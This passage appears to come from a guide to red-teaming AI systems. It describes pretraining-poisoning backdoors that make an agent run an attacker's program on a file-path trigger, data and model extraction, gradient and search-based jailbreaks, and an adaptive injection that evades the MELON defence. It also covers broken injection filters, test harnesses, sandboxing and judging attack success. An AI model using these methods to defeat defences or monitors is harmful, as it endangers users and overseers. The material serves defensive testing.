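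Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. After the clean training, the largest model still issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The smallest model did so for 13.1% and 2.1%.

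Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every request were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per run would produce the 92.7% success rate. That chance is still a serious risk for an agent that encounters the trigger every day. The amount of poisoned data was also large, at about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. But the biggest model's backdoor still worked sometimes when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 tokens, although that result comes from a single training run.

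According to Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor attack needs control of both the training data and the later input. The file-path trigger removes the need to control the input, because the victim's own folders supply the path. Ordinary testing would not have raised suspicion, because without the trigger the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, but nobody has shown that this trend continues to the much larger models that companies sell.

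A red team that receives a finished model is very unlikely to guess such a trigger, but it can ask where the training data came from and who could have changed it. It can also assume that the backdoor exists and test what would follow by running a harmless command of the same kind in the agent's environment. If an ordinary network rule blocks unknown addresses, the download fails and the attacker's program never runs, even if the machine-learning specialist never finds the backdoor.

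### Leaked data, copied models and unsafe files

Suppose the office assistant gives an employee a customer's private phone number. The number may come from a file that the scaffold retrieved or from the model's weights, or the model may have invented it. The tester turns off retrieval and memory and asks again in a new session. If the number still appears, she checks that it is genuine, that it was in the training data, and that nothing in her question gave it away. She has extracted training data only if all three are true. The repair depends on the source, because a permission check fixes a leak from the file store but does nothing about a number stored in the weights.

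Membership inference is a less obvious leak, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if all the records came from patients of one clinic. A tester compares the model's confidence on records from the training set with its confidence on similar records outside it. A consistent difference reveals membership, even though each answer looks harmless on its own.

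Attackers may use model extraction to steal a product or to prepare another attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers trained a model to imitate the email filter of the security company Proofpoint, then used what they learned from the imitation to get past the filter. Limiting queries slows such attacks, but the limit has to be strict because recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

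An unsafe model file can do damage before anyone queries the model. A file in Python's pickle format, for instance, can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. Formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of them, but a model in a safe format may still have learned harmful behaviour. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted are in the weights and would remain after conversion to any format. A tester should therefore inspect the format first, load the file on a machine with no passwords or network access, and assess the model's behaviour separately.

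### How a program finds an attack

Automated attacks repeat a loop: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the best and propose again. Gradient-based attacks use the model's own mathematics to make the proposals. The gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the model's score changes as that number changes. To lower the score *s* that a detector gives an image *x*, the simplest method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that helps:

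x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

A very simple detector might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. An attacker can use the gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.01, a barely visible 1% of the brightness range, then lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

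Text is harder to attack because words can't be changed by small amounts. A well-known method called GCG uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens, tries them and keeps the best. It needs the model's weights and takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token suffix.

Search-based attacks need only the target's outputs. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, another scores the results, and a program keeps the attempts that score well and differ from one another. A search improves only the collection of attempts, whereas a learned attack uses the scores to train the model that writes them.

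An attacker can run any of these unchanged against every target. An attack becomes adaptive when the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to change the attack. For example, a defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, an instruction in the outside text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. A search for injections that didn't use any information about MELON beat it 76% of the time with one open model. With a description of the defence, the search found injections that told the model to ignore them if it was only summarising. The agent then made the injected tool call only in the first run, which avoided the alarm, and the success rate rose to 95%.

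### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The MELON result comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

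| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special symbols | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds text, optimised against known jailbreaks, to the prompt | 98% (learned), 96% (gradient) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
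| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model for agents to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters that flag suspicious text | 90% or more each |
| PIGuard | A filter of the same kind | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
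| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

These rates can't be compared with those from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which counted each chat as a try. In the search attacks here, one try was a whole scenario, with up to 800 queries to find something that worked. That is the stricter test of a defence, and it represents an attacker who can practise undisturbed. An attacker who can send only three emails before somebody notices would do much worse.

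The table's rates for the filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and results differ between models. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack: the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without any defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat it too, but they didn't show this. The known attack supplied with their benchmark never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A team that used only that attack would have approved the undefended model and given a perfect score to any defence it added.

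Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard, so the filter that best resisted attacks also stopped much of the useful work. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would have failed in most scenarios, though such agents can do fewer kinds of task. The result therefore covers defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, and it fits NVIDIA's preference for rules outside the model.

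More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They wrote text for an agent to read, watched what it did and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or that a defence might be in place, but between them they beat every challenge. In the 29 comparable scenarios, at least one person always succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares many people's attempts with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

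MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it made attacks much harder but not impossible. With Spotlighting, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two figures may reflect different people at different stages of practice, so the rise doesn't prove that Spotlighting helps attackers.

### Whether a red team needs gradients

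One of Microsoft's lessons from testing a hundred products is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues support this with several claims, some stronger than others.

Some people say that real attackers use simple tricks, and cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers examined 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain and found that attackers had altered 100 of them by cropping, masking or blurring. This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but not that sophisticated ones are rare, because an attack that fooled the detector completely would have produced a confident answer and would not have been among the images examined.

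They also say that simple methods often work as well as gradients, or better. For language models, the results of the human competition strongly support this, and Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable. They used one against only one defence, RPO, where the learned attack did slightly better. For image classifiers, the reverse has been true, and gradient methods that need little computation broke defences far more effectively than people could. The choice of method for images depends on whether the change may be visible. Bullwinkel's team got a model that reads images to give forbidden answers by writing the request across a picture, but this wouldn't help an attacker whose altered image has to look normal to a human inspector.

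Microsoft's point that a model is only one part of a system holds up best. In one operation, its red team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover internal functions, used outside content to make the model write a script that called them, and then ran the script to take private data. Gradient-based methods would not have replaced the team's knowledge of how those parts fitted together.

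The last claim is that gradient methods take too much computation and need access that commercial products don't give, which is true of a closed chatbot. But anyone can download an open-weight model and compute gradients on it, and an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another. Of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, only Model Armor is proprietary. An attacker can practise on a copy of an open filter for weeks without leaving a trace in the owner's logs.

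So the maxim is sound advice about where to start on a product built around a closed language model. It would be bad advice for a team testing a face-recognition system, and it doesn't mean that a team needs no machine-learning knowledge. Thompson, in *Evolving red teaming for AI environments*, argues that testers without data-science skills are likely to report unsafe systems as safe. He heads IBM's security testers and is advertising their service, and he offers no evidence. There is some evidence from the twelve defences, though it doesn't quite support his claim. The developers of Data Sentinel had tested it with GCG and some adaptive attacks of their own, and almost none succeeded. They knew machine learning and used gradients, but they still overestimated their defence because their attacks were too weak.

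Suppose a company buys an injection filter for its payments assistant. A tester tries 1,000 known injections from the internet, the filter blocks 995, and she approves it. A colleague who knows how such filters learn could test it more thoroughly without computing any gradients. He would first ask whether those injections were in the filter's training data, in which case the test would mostly measure memorisation. He would also run them without the filter, since the model might have resisted them all anyway. Then he would write new injections that look like ordinary payment correspondence, use the confidence scores from a downloaded copy of the filter to find wording it rates as less suspicious, and count how many genuine invoices the filter blocks.

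A tester attacking an image detector might need to use gradients and know when to distrust them. Some defences make gradients useless without making the model more robust, so a standard attack tool finds no successful attack and the detector appears to pass. A tester who understands the method would check this result by removing the limit on how much the tool can change the image. Almost any detector should then fail, so if this one doesn't, the tool is probably broken.

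## Red-team software and isolated test environments

A tester can send twenty emails to an assistant by hand and note what happened. Repeating them in three languages against two versions of the model takes 120 trials, and few people would record the last as carefully as the first. Red teams therefore use a test harness, software that sends attacks to a target, records the responses and scores them. Most harnesses have six parts: a connection to the target, a source of attacks, transformations, a conversation driver, a judge and a log.

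### One harmless test, part by part

To test whether the office assistant follows instructions hidden in a supplier's document, the team can add a line to a delivery notice asking for the summary to end with the word "marigold", which a real notice is unlikely to contain. The team doesn't have to make the assistant steal anything.

The harness needs two connections here, one to put the file in the shared folder and one to talk to the assistant. According to Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT, the toolkit its red team built, a target is often a model but can also be a storage account that a model reads later. The source of attacks supplies a delivery notice with a gap where the harness inserts the instruction. A transformation then, for example, translates the notice into Polish or turns it into a Word file.

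The conversation driver uploads the file, opens a new session, asks for a summary and reads the answer. If "marigold" is missing, the driver can try another version, up to a limit the tester sets. The judge can be a simple rule that the summary must end with that word. A rule that searched for the word anywhere would also count as a success a summary that warned the employee about the odd request.

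The log keeps the notice, the model's full input, the tool calls, the answer and the verdict. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a log that stores each prompt before and after transformation. If the Polish version fails, the tester can check whether the translation preserved the instruction before concluding that the assistant resists attacks in Polish.

The two best-known open tools use different names for these parts:

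| Part | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the target | Target | Generator |
| Source of attacks | Dataset | Probe |
| Transformation | Converter | Often part of the probe |
| Conversation driver | Attack (formerly orchestrator) | Probe and harness |
| Judge | Scorer | Detector |
| Log | Memory | Report and hit log |

In PyRIT, "memory" means the tester's record, not the memory of the agent under test. In garak, "harness" means only the part that runs the probes and detectors. PyRIT has a dummy target that prints whatever it receives, so the tester can read the finished notice before sending it to the assistant.

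### What the main tools are built for

garak is a scanner from NVIDIA. A tester points it at a model, and by default it runs every probe it has. Each probe sends one kind of prompt, such as instructions in an unusual encoding, and garak's detectors examine the outputs for signs of failure. It is a quick way to find out whether a model falls for well-known attacks.

The current version also includes Agent Breaker, a multi-turn probe for agents that use tools. The tester can describe the agent's tools in a file or have the probe query the agent about them. According to garak's documentation, a second model looks for weaknesses in each tool and writes attacks to exploit them. Another model judges from the agent's replies whether an attack worked. A judge that checks only replies would probably miss attacks like those required in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where participants had to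 make an agent do harm without revealing it in its reply.

PyRIT suits a tester who expects to need several turns to reach an objective. One model writes the attacks, reads the target's answers and adjusts its next message. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password at each of ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page now lists a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the original Python library, so PyRIT differs less from garak than it did in 2024.

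Promptfoo is mainly for developers who want to repeat the same tests whenever they change an application. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) explains that the tests are in a configuration file. The system that builds the software can run them automatically. Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the office assistant's system prompt telling it to be more helpful with attachments. If the "marigold" test used to pass and now fails, the developer finds out before releasing the change.

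In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also promised to keep improving the open-source version. The purchase gives OpenAI an interest in a tool that customers may use to compare its models with those of its competitors. Microsoft and NVIDIA have similar interests in their own tools, and Dreadnode, the company behind *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, sells an alternative to all three. These interests don't prove that any tool is biased, but a team should keep its most important tests in a form that it can move to another tool.

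AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, covers more of the software around a model. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, divide the attack surface into four layers and use a different method for each:

1. **Infrastructure.** Fixed rules identify AI software on a network and compare its version with lists of known flaws. There are 1,443 such rules for 75 components.
2. **Protocols and tools.** A language model reads the code of an MCP server or of an add-on package for agents, looking for flaws that no fixed rule describes. It can also test a running server by calling its tools.
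3. **Agent behaviour.** A language model holds a conversation with the agent and tries to make it reveal secrets or misuse its tools.
4. **The model.** The software sends many disguised versions of harmful requests, and another model judges the answers.

Yang and colleagues note that the number of rules measures the tool's scope, not how well it works. They also claim almost no false alarms at the first layer, but this can't be true for every kind of finding. Some rules confirm an exposure by fetching the exposed file, while another 87 report a flaw whenever they detect the product, regardless of version. A tester should follow up both kinds of finding, but only the first is close to proof.

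The code reviewer at the second layer is vulnerable to prompt injection, because a malicious server's code can contain a comment with instructions for any model that reads it. Yang and colleagues therefore have their auditor treat everything it examines as untrusted. Any team that uses a language model to read hostile material needs the same precaution, including a team whose judge model reads an attacked agent's output.

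AgentDojo and Inspect come from research. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released AgentDojo in 2024. It gives an agent simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools and plants prompt injections in the data they return. It checks the state of the simulation, so an agent that claims to have refused a payment still fails if the money has moved. It also checks whether the agent completed the user's task, which exposes defences that block attacks by preventing the agent from doing useful work.

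Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluations. A researcher supplies the tasks, the agent and the scoring method, and Inspect runs the trials and records them. It can run an agent's tool calls inside a container, a closed-off set of programs and files, but the researcher has to decide what the container can access.

For the office assistant, a team might use AI-Infra-Guard to examine the servers, PyRIT to develop new injections and Promptfoo to repeat the successful ones after each change. AgentDojo would help the team compare models before choosing one, but it would test them with its own mailbox and tools, and the company's may have different flaws.

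### What PyRIT could and could not do for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), published in June with the OWASP AI Exchange, is a hands-on study of whether the toolkit is suitable for red-teaming agents. PyRIT did well at the work it was designed for. It could send prompts in bulk, hold multi-turn conversations, transform prompts, score answers and export the log. It could also test how a model answered someone who claimed a higher role or tried to change the model's goal.

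PyRIT evaluated only the text of an agent's reply, without access to its tool calls or internal state, and had no built-in way to test several agents working together. It could hold long conversations but couldn't detect gradual changes in the agent's behaviour over them. The study estimates PyRIT's support for testing agents at 80% where the prompt and reply are enough and at 40% where the tester must see the whole system. It doesn't show how it calculated these figures, so they are best read as opinions.

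The study's own test plan illustrates the problem. For tool misuse, it lists 20 requests to type to a chat model, including one to transfer money through a financial service. A model without a payment tool can't move money even if it agrees, and a refusal reveals little about how an agent that pays invoices every day would respond to the same instruction inside an invoice. For memory poisoning, the plan lists 20 claims, such as that there was an earlier agreement to ignore a rule. These test whether a model believes a false statement about the past. They don't put a note in an agent's memory or check whether it affects a later session.

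Some of the other criticisms are out of date. The study used GPT-4 and older PyRIT components, and it mentions a limited choice of ready-made scenarios and connections. Rubinlake's *PyRIT* dates the toolkit's version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026, several weeks after the study. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* page lists built-in scenarios for jailbreaks, data leakage, scams and other risks, and the toolkit can now operate a complete application through a web browser. Microsoft also offers a hosted red-teaming agent that tests for prohibited actions and leaks of sensitive data (Microsoft, 2025).

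Besides reaching the complete application, a team must give the judge evidence of what the agent did. PyRIT's parts are interchangeable, so the team can write its own scorer to do this. For the office assistant, the scorer could ignore the reply and check whether the price list arrived at a simulated mail server. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise says that tests of real tool use need a connection to the agent's own records. Writing that connection takes programming and knowledge of the particular agent, so a new user of any of these tools shouldn't expect to run a full agent test on the first day.

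### When a scan finds nothing

Suppose a company runs a scanner that sends its office assistant 84 prompts, ten times each, and the report shows that all 840 attempts passed. The assistant may have resisted every prompt, but several other causes would produce the same report.

The scan may never have reached the assistant. If the tester's login expired after the first minute, the scanner received about 800 copies of an error page, which contains no forbidden content. The tester should read a few answers from the beginning, middle and end of the log and, as a control, run the scan on a target that is certain to fail. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes two dummy targets that help with this, one that returns an empty answer and one that repeats the prompt. If a prompt contains the forbidden phrase that a detector searches for, the repeating target should set off the detector.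 If it doesn't, the detector is broken or the tester has misunderstood it.

The scan may also have tested the wrong thing. Many scanners connect directly to the model, which has no mailbox, shared folder or system prompt until the scaffold supplies them. A perfect score on 840 typed messages doesn't show how the system would handle an instruction in a supplier's file. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence the question requires, and that otherwise "no amount of execution can compensate for the mismatch".

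A model can also pass a test because it lacks an ability the attack depends on. In NVIDIA's example, an old GPT-3 model was vulnerable to only two kinds of encoded instruction, while the newer ChatGPT was vulnerable to many more, probably because the older model couldn't decode most of them. A pass from an old model is therefore no reason to skip the test when a company replaces it with a more capable one.

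The scan could also have missed prompts that work only rarely. If all 84 prompts worked 1% of the time, the chance of all 840 attempts failing would be 0.99⁸⁴⁰, or about 0.02%, so the scan is good evidence against a weakness that general. But if only one prompt worked 1% of the time, the scan would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing it. If that prompt worked 10% of the time, the chance of missing it would be about 35%. An attacker who knew which prompt it was could send it a hundred times.

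Scans of ordinary software can also miss vulnerabilities. AI-Infra-Guard treats a version labelled "latest" as newer than any numbered version, so a copy installed as "latest" a year ago and never updated could pass every rule that looks for versions below a certain number. The tester can catch this by checking the actual version on the server.

A clean report from a second scanner adds less assurance than it seems to. PyRIT has a scenario named after garak, and its version 1.0.0 adopted more garak techniques, according to Rubinlake, so the two tools share some attacks. Both also rely largely on published attacks, which the developer may have trained the model to resist. Rubinlake's *Garak* assessment recommends the scanner as a baseline and advises against releasing a product on its scores alone.

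A clean scan with a working control is useful because it shows that these prompts, in this form, produced nothing the detector recognised on this version of the system. If the next version fails 30 times, the developer knows that something got worse. A clean scan also lets the red team spend its time on attacks the scanner can't make. The finding should state what was and wasn't tested: "84 published prompts, ten trials each, sent to the model without tools on 5 October; no detections; the control failed as expected; indirect injection not tested." This wording is less reassuring than "no vulnerabilities found", but the owner can see from it what to test next.

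### A safe place to run an agent

A successful test attack on an agent can make it send an email, delete a folder or pay an invoice, whereas an attack on a chatbot may only produce offensive text that the tester alone reads. The team therefore needs an environment where the agent can complete such actions without harming anyone.

*BlackIce* (2025) describes a container with a collection of red-team tools already installed, so testers don't have to make them work together. The container holds the attacker's software, so it doesn't isolate the system being tested. If the assistant under attack is connected to the company's real mail server, it will still send real email.

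**Simulated services** replace the systems that the agent could harm. A simulated mail server, for example, accepts messages without delivering them. It has to behave realistically. If the agent gets an error when it tries to send the price list, it may give up, and the tester may record this as resistance. A simulation can also hide a flaw. If the test calendar doesn't email its guests, the team won't discover that a calendar entry can carry data out of the company. The team should compare each simulated service with the real one and list the side effects it leaves out.

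**Fake credentials** let an agent steal a password that opens nothing outside the test. Each trial should use a different password, so that if one appears somewhere unexpected, the team knows which trial leaked it. Invented companies should have web addresses ending in ".test", which are reserved for testing, because other made-up addresses may belong to real businesses. The harness also has real credentials, such as the key to the model provider, which the Cloud Security Alliance suggests keeping in environment variables or a key vault. Environment variables are fine on the tester's machine, but not in the agent's container, where the agent could print them.

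**Blocking outbound traffic** is the main protection if the agent finds an address that the simulation doesn't cover. As NVIDIA recommends for agents in general, only a short list of connections should stay open. The scaffold usually needs a connection to the model provider, but the container for tool calls doesn't. Before any model runs, a tester should try to contact an outside server that the team owns from every part of the environment, including the browser. If any attempt succeeds, the environment isn't ready.

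**Resets** return the mailbox, files and memory to the same state before each trial. Without them, if the third of twenty trials plants a note that makes all later trials succeed, the log shows 18 successes out of 20, although the attack may have worked only once. Restoring a saved copy of the whole environment is safer than deleting what the tester thinks the agent changed, because the agent may have changed something else.

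Full traces record the model's input, the tool calls, the network traffic and the state of each service before and after the trial. The team should store them where the agent can't edit them. Without traces, the team may know that the price list reached the simulated mail server but not which document caused this, so the owner won't know what to repair.

**A stop procedure** states what ends a run and who can end it. Any attempt to contact an address outside the permitted list should stop the agent automatically. The team should cut the network first, then pause the machines without deleting them, because it will need the evidence. The procedure should also name the person who informs an outside organisation if the agent has reached its systems. The team should rehearse the procedure with a harmless alarm.

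A written scope lists the systems, accounts, dates and actions that the owner has approved. The owner can give permission only for its own systems, so if the assistant uses another company's calendar or cloud storage, the team needs that company's consent or a simulated version of the service. Putting the scope in the agent's prompt is useful, but the agent may misread or ignore it, so the network rules also have to match the written scope.

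### Evaluations that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had reached real companies during misconfigured evaluations. These are among the best-resourced AI developers, so a smaller red team has little reason to assume that its environment is isolated just because it was meant to be.

A misconfigured environment can turn an authorised test into an unauthorised attack without any change in the model's behaviour. A model told to break into a fictional company has no reliable way to recognise a real one, so a real server that responds looks like the next step of the exercise. Telling the model that everything it can reach is part of the test makes this worse, because a single connection left open by mistake makes that statement false.

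Isolation is therefore a red-team skill as well as a job for the people who run the computers. The team should make the same inventory for its test environment as for a customer's product, and then try to escape from it. Somebody who didn't build the environment should do this, because the builder will tend to check the barriers he remembers putting up. The work requires knowledge of networks, containers and cloud permissions, which a team of prompt writers may not have.

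A configuration checklist can't find an unknown flaw like the one that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, but a second barrier can limit its effects. If two barriers each fail once in 100 runs and fail independently, both will fail in the same run once in 10,000. But if one configuration file controls both, a single mistake in it can open both, and the second barrier adds almost no protection. The alarm on outbound traffic should therefore run on a separate system, under a different account, and somebody should be on duty to respond to it.

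The precautions should grow with what the agent can do. An assistant that only summarises invented emails needs little more than a test account. An agent that writes and runs code, works for days and scores points for breaking into computers needs every precaution, since the team is rewarding it for finding a way through barriers. If the team can't both stop such an agent and account for every connection it made, it should run a smaller test first.

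## Judging an attack and counting successes

After each trial, the team uses a judge to decide whether the attack worked, based on a log of what the assistant did. The judge can be a rule, a program, a model or a person. Any mistakes it makes affect the attack success rate, which also depends on what the team counts as one try.

### Four kinds of judge

A judge needs a definition of success, and many studies never give one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. A definition should state whether an attack succeeds whenever the model does what was requested, or only when the output could also cause harm. A model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke has complied without harming anyone. For the office assistant, the threat model specifies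 the harm, which occurs when the price list reaches someone outside the company.

The simplest judge searches the answer for certain words. Many jailbreak studies count a success whenever the answer contains no refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that". Under this rule, a joke counts as a success, and an apology followed by the dangerous answer counts as a refusal.

For an agent, a program can check what happened, such as whether the price list arrived at the simulated mail server or whether the agent made a particular tool call. This is usually the best evidence, but the check covers only the routes its author thought of. A check on email will miss a price list sent in a calendar entry, and a check on tool calls may count an email as a success even though the mail server rejected it. The team should also run the same task without the attack. If the agent sometimes sends the price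 list to the wrong person without it, some of the apparent successes were not caused by the injection.

A language model can compare thousands of answers with written criteria. A person may understand the answers better but works slowly and can judge only subjects they know. An annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Wording can also mislead people. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), two people labelled 80 harmful answers surrounded by harmless text and disagreed on five. All five were still harmful, and in two of them an opening refusal had misled the dissenting annotator.

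### How far to trust an automated judge

Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which two older open models had produced under attack by GCG, the gradient method. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the answers as successes. Four of the judges made these errors:

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
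| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation classifies the answer without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for many of its misses. GPT-4o, given stated criteria and a yes-or-no question, came closest to the human labels. When GPT-4o instead gave scores from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

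The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Based on human labels, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3, which is no real difference. The rates were 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation as the judge, and 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, though the HarmBench gap could be chance.

All eight judges rejected 918 of the answers and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. Automated judges therefore agree about plain refusals and disagree about most successes. This helps to explain a much worse result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance on average. People had labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals.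 The result therefore applies to doubtful answers, not to a whole log. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

In other recent checks, the accuracy of automated judges ranged from good to poor. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreaks, a model judge that counted only the top score as a success agreed with one human annotator on 95 of 100 answers and with another on 96. Gao tested three small models as judges, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. He didn't tune their instructions or test a leading model. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% in Gao's test, which used validation data from the classifier's own developers, but only 56% in the test by Wan and colleagues.

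A judge's published accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another system. The team should label a sample from its own log, including answers the judge didn't flag. If real successes are rare, a random sample will contain hardly any, so the team should also add known successes and check how many the judge flags.

### Why most reported successes can be false

Suppose 0.5% of attacks on an assistant succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 1% of the failures. In 20,000 tries there are 100 successes and 19,900 failures, so the judge flags 90 successes and 199 failures. About 69% of the 289 flagged tries are false positives, even though the judge labels about 99% of all tries correctly. The measured success rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

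Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A team that knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate from the measured one. Here the true rate is (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%. But when successes are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 1.4% instead of 1%, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of only about 0.05%. Having a person check all 289 flagged tries is safer.

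False alarms matter less when attacks often succeed. *ATTCK-R* (2026), another paper on automated jailbreaks, compared three model judges with human labels on 300 conversations and chose the best. That judge wrongly counted about 12% of failures as successes and missed about 15% of successes. If 45% of attacks actually succeed, these errors nearly cancel out and the measured rate is also about 45%. If only 5% succeed, the measured rate would be about 16%.

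### Judging the action and the reply separately

In most scenarios in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a program judged the agent's action and a language model judged its reply. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and every score had to be above 7 for the reply to pass. The organisers chose this threshold based on experience with earlier contests and didn't test it on the new data.

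The action shows whether the harm occurred, and the reply shows whether the user would notice. A team that saves both verdicts for each trial can report the rate of all thefts and the lower rate of concealed ones.

### Attempts, scenarios and transferred attacks

The Arena produced three success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, and each answers a different question:

| What the organisers counted | Result | Question it answers |
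|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% of about 12,000 | How often did a participant's attempt work? |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37, or 35% | In how many situations did anyone find a way in? |
| Successful reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% of 2,679 | How often did attacks already known to work also work here? |

Clumsy attempts lower the first rate without making the model any safer. The second can only rise as people make more attempts, so it is meaningful only if the amount of effort is also known. The third depends on which attacks the organisers selected. It also measures more than transfer, because 44 of the 2,679 attacks had already succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those worked again, out of roughly 67 successes in total. Without the 44 attacks, the rate would be at most about 1.7%.

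The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the Arena could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Across all models, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 prompts produced at least one answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful answers, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

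### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 0.005 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. An attack that fails 199 times out of 200 is therefore still a serious risk if nobody limits the number of tries.

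Real tries are seldom both independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose 5% of attack emails work one time in ten and the rest never work. The average success rate is again 0.5%. An attacker who writes a new email for each try still has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. But one who sends the same email 100 times has only about a 5% chance, because that email is probably one that never works.

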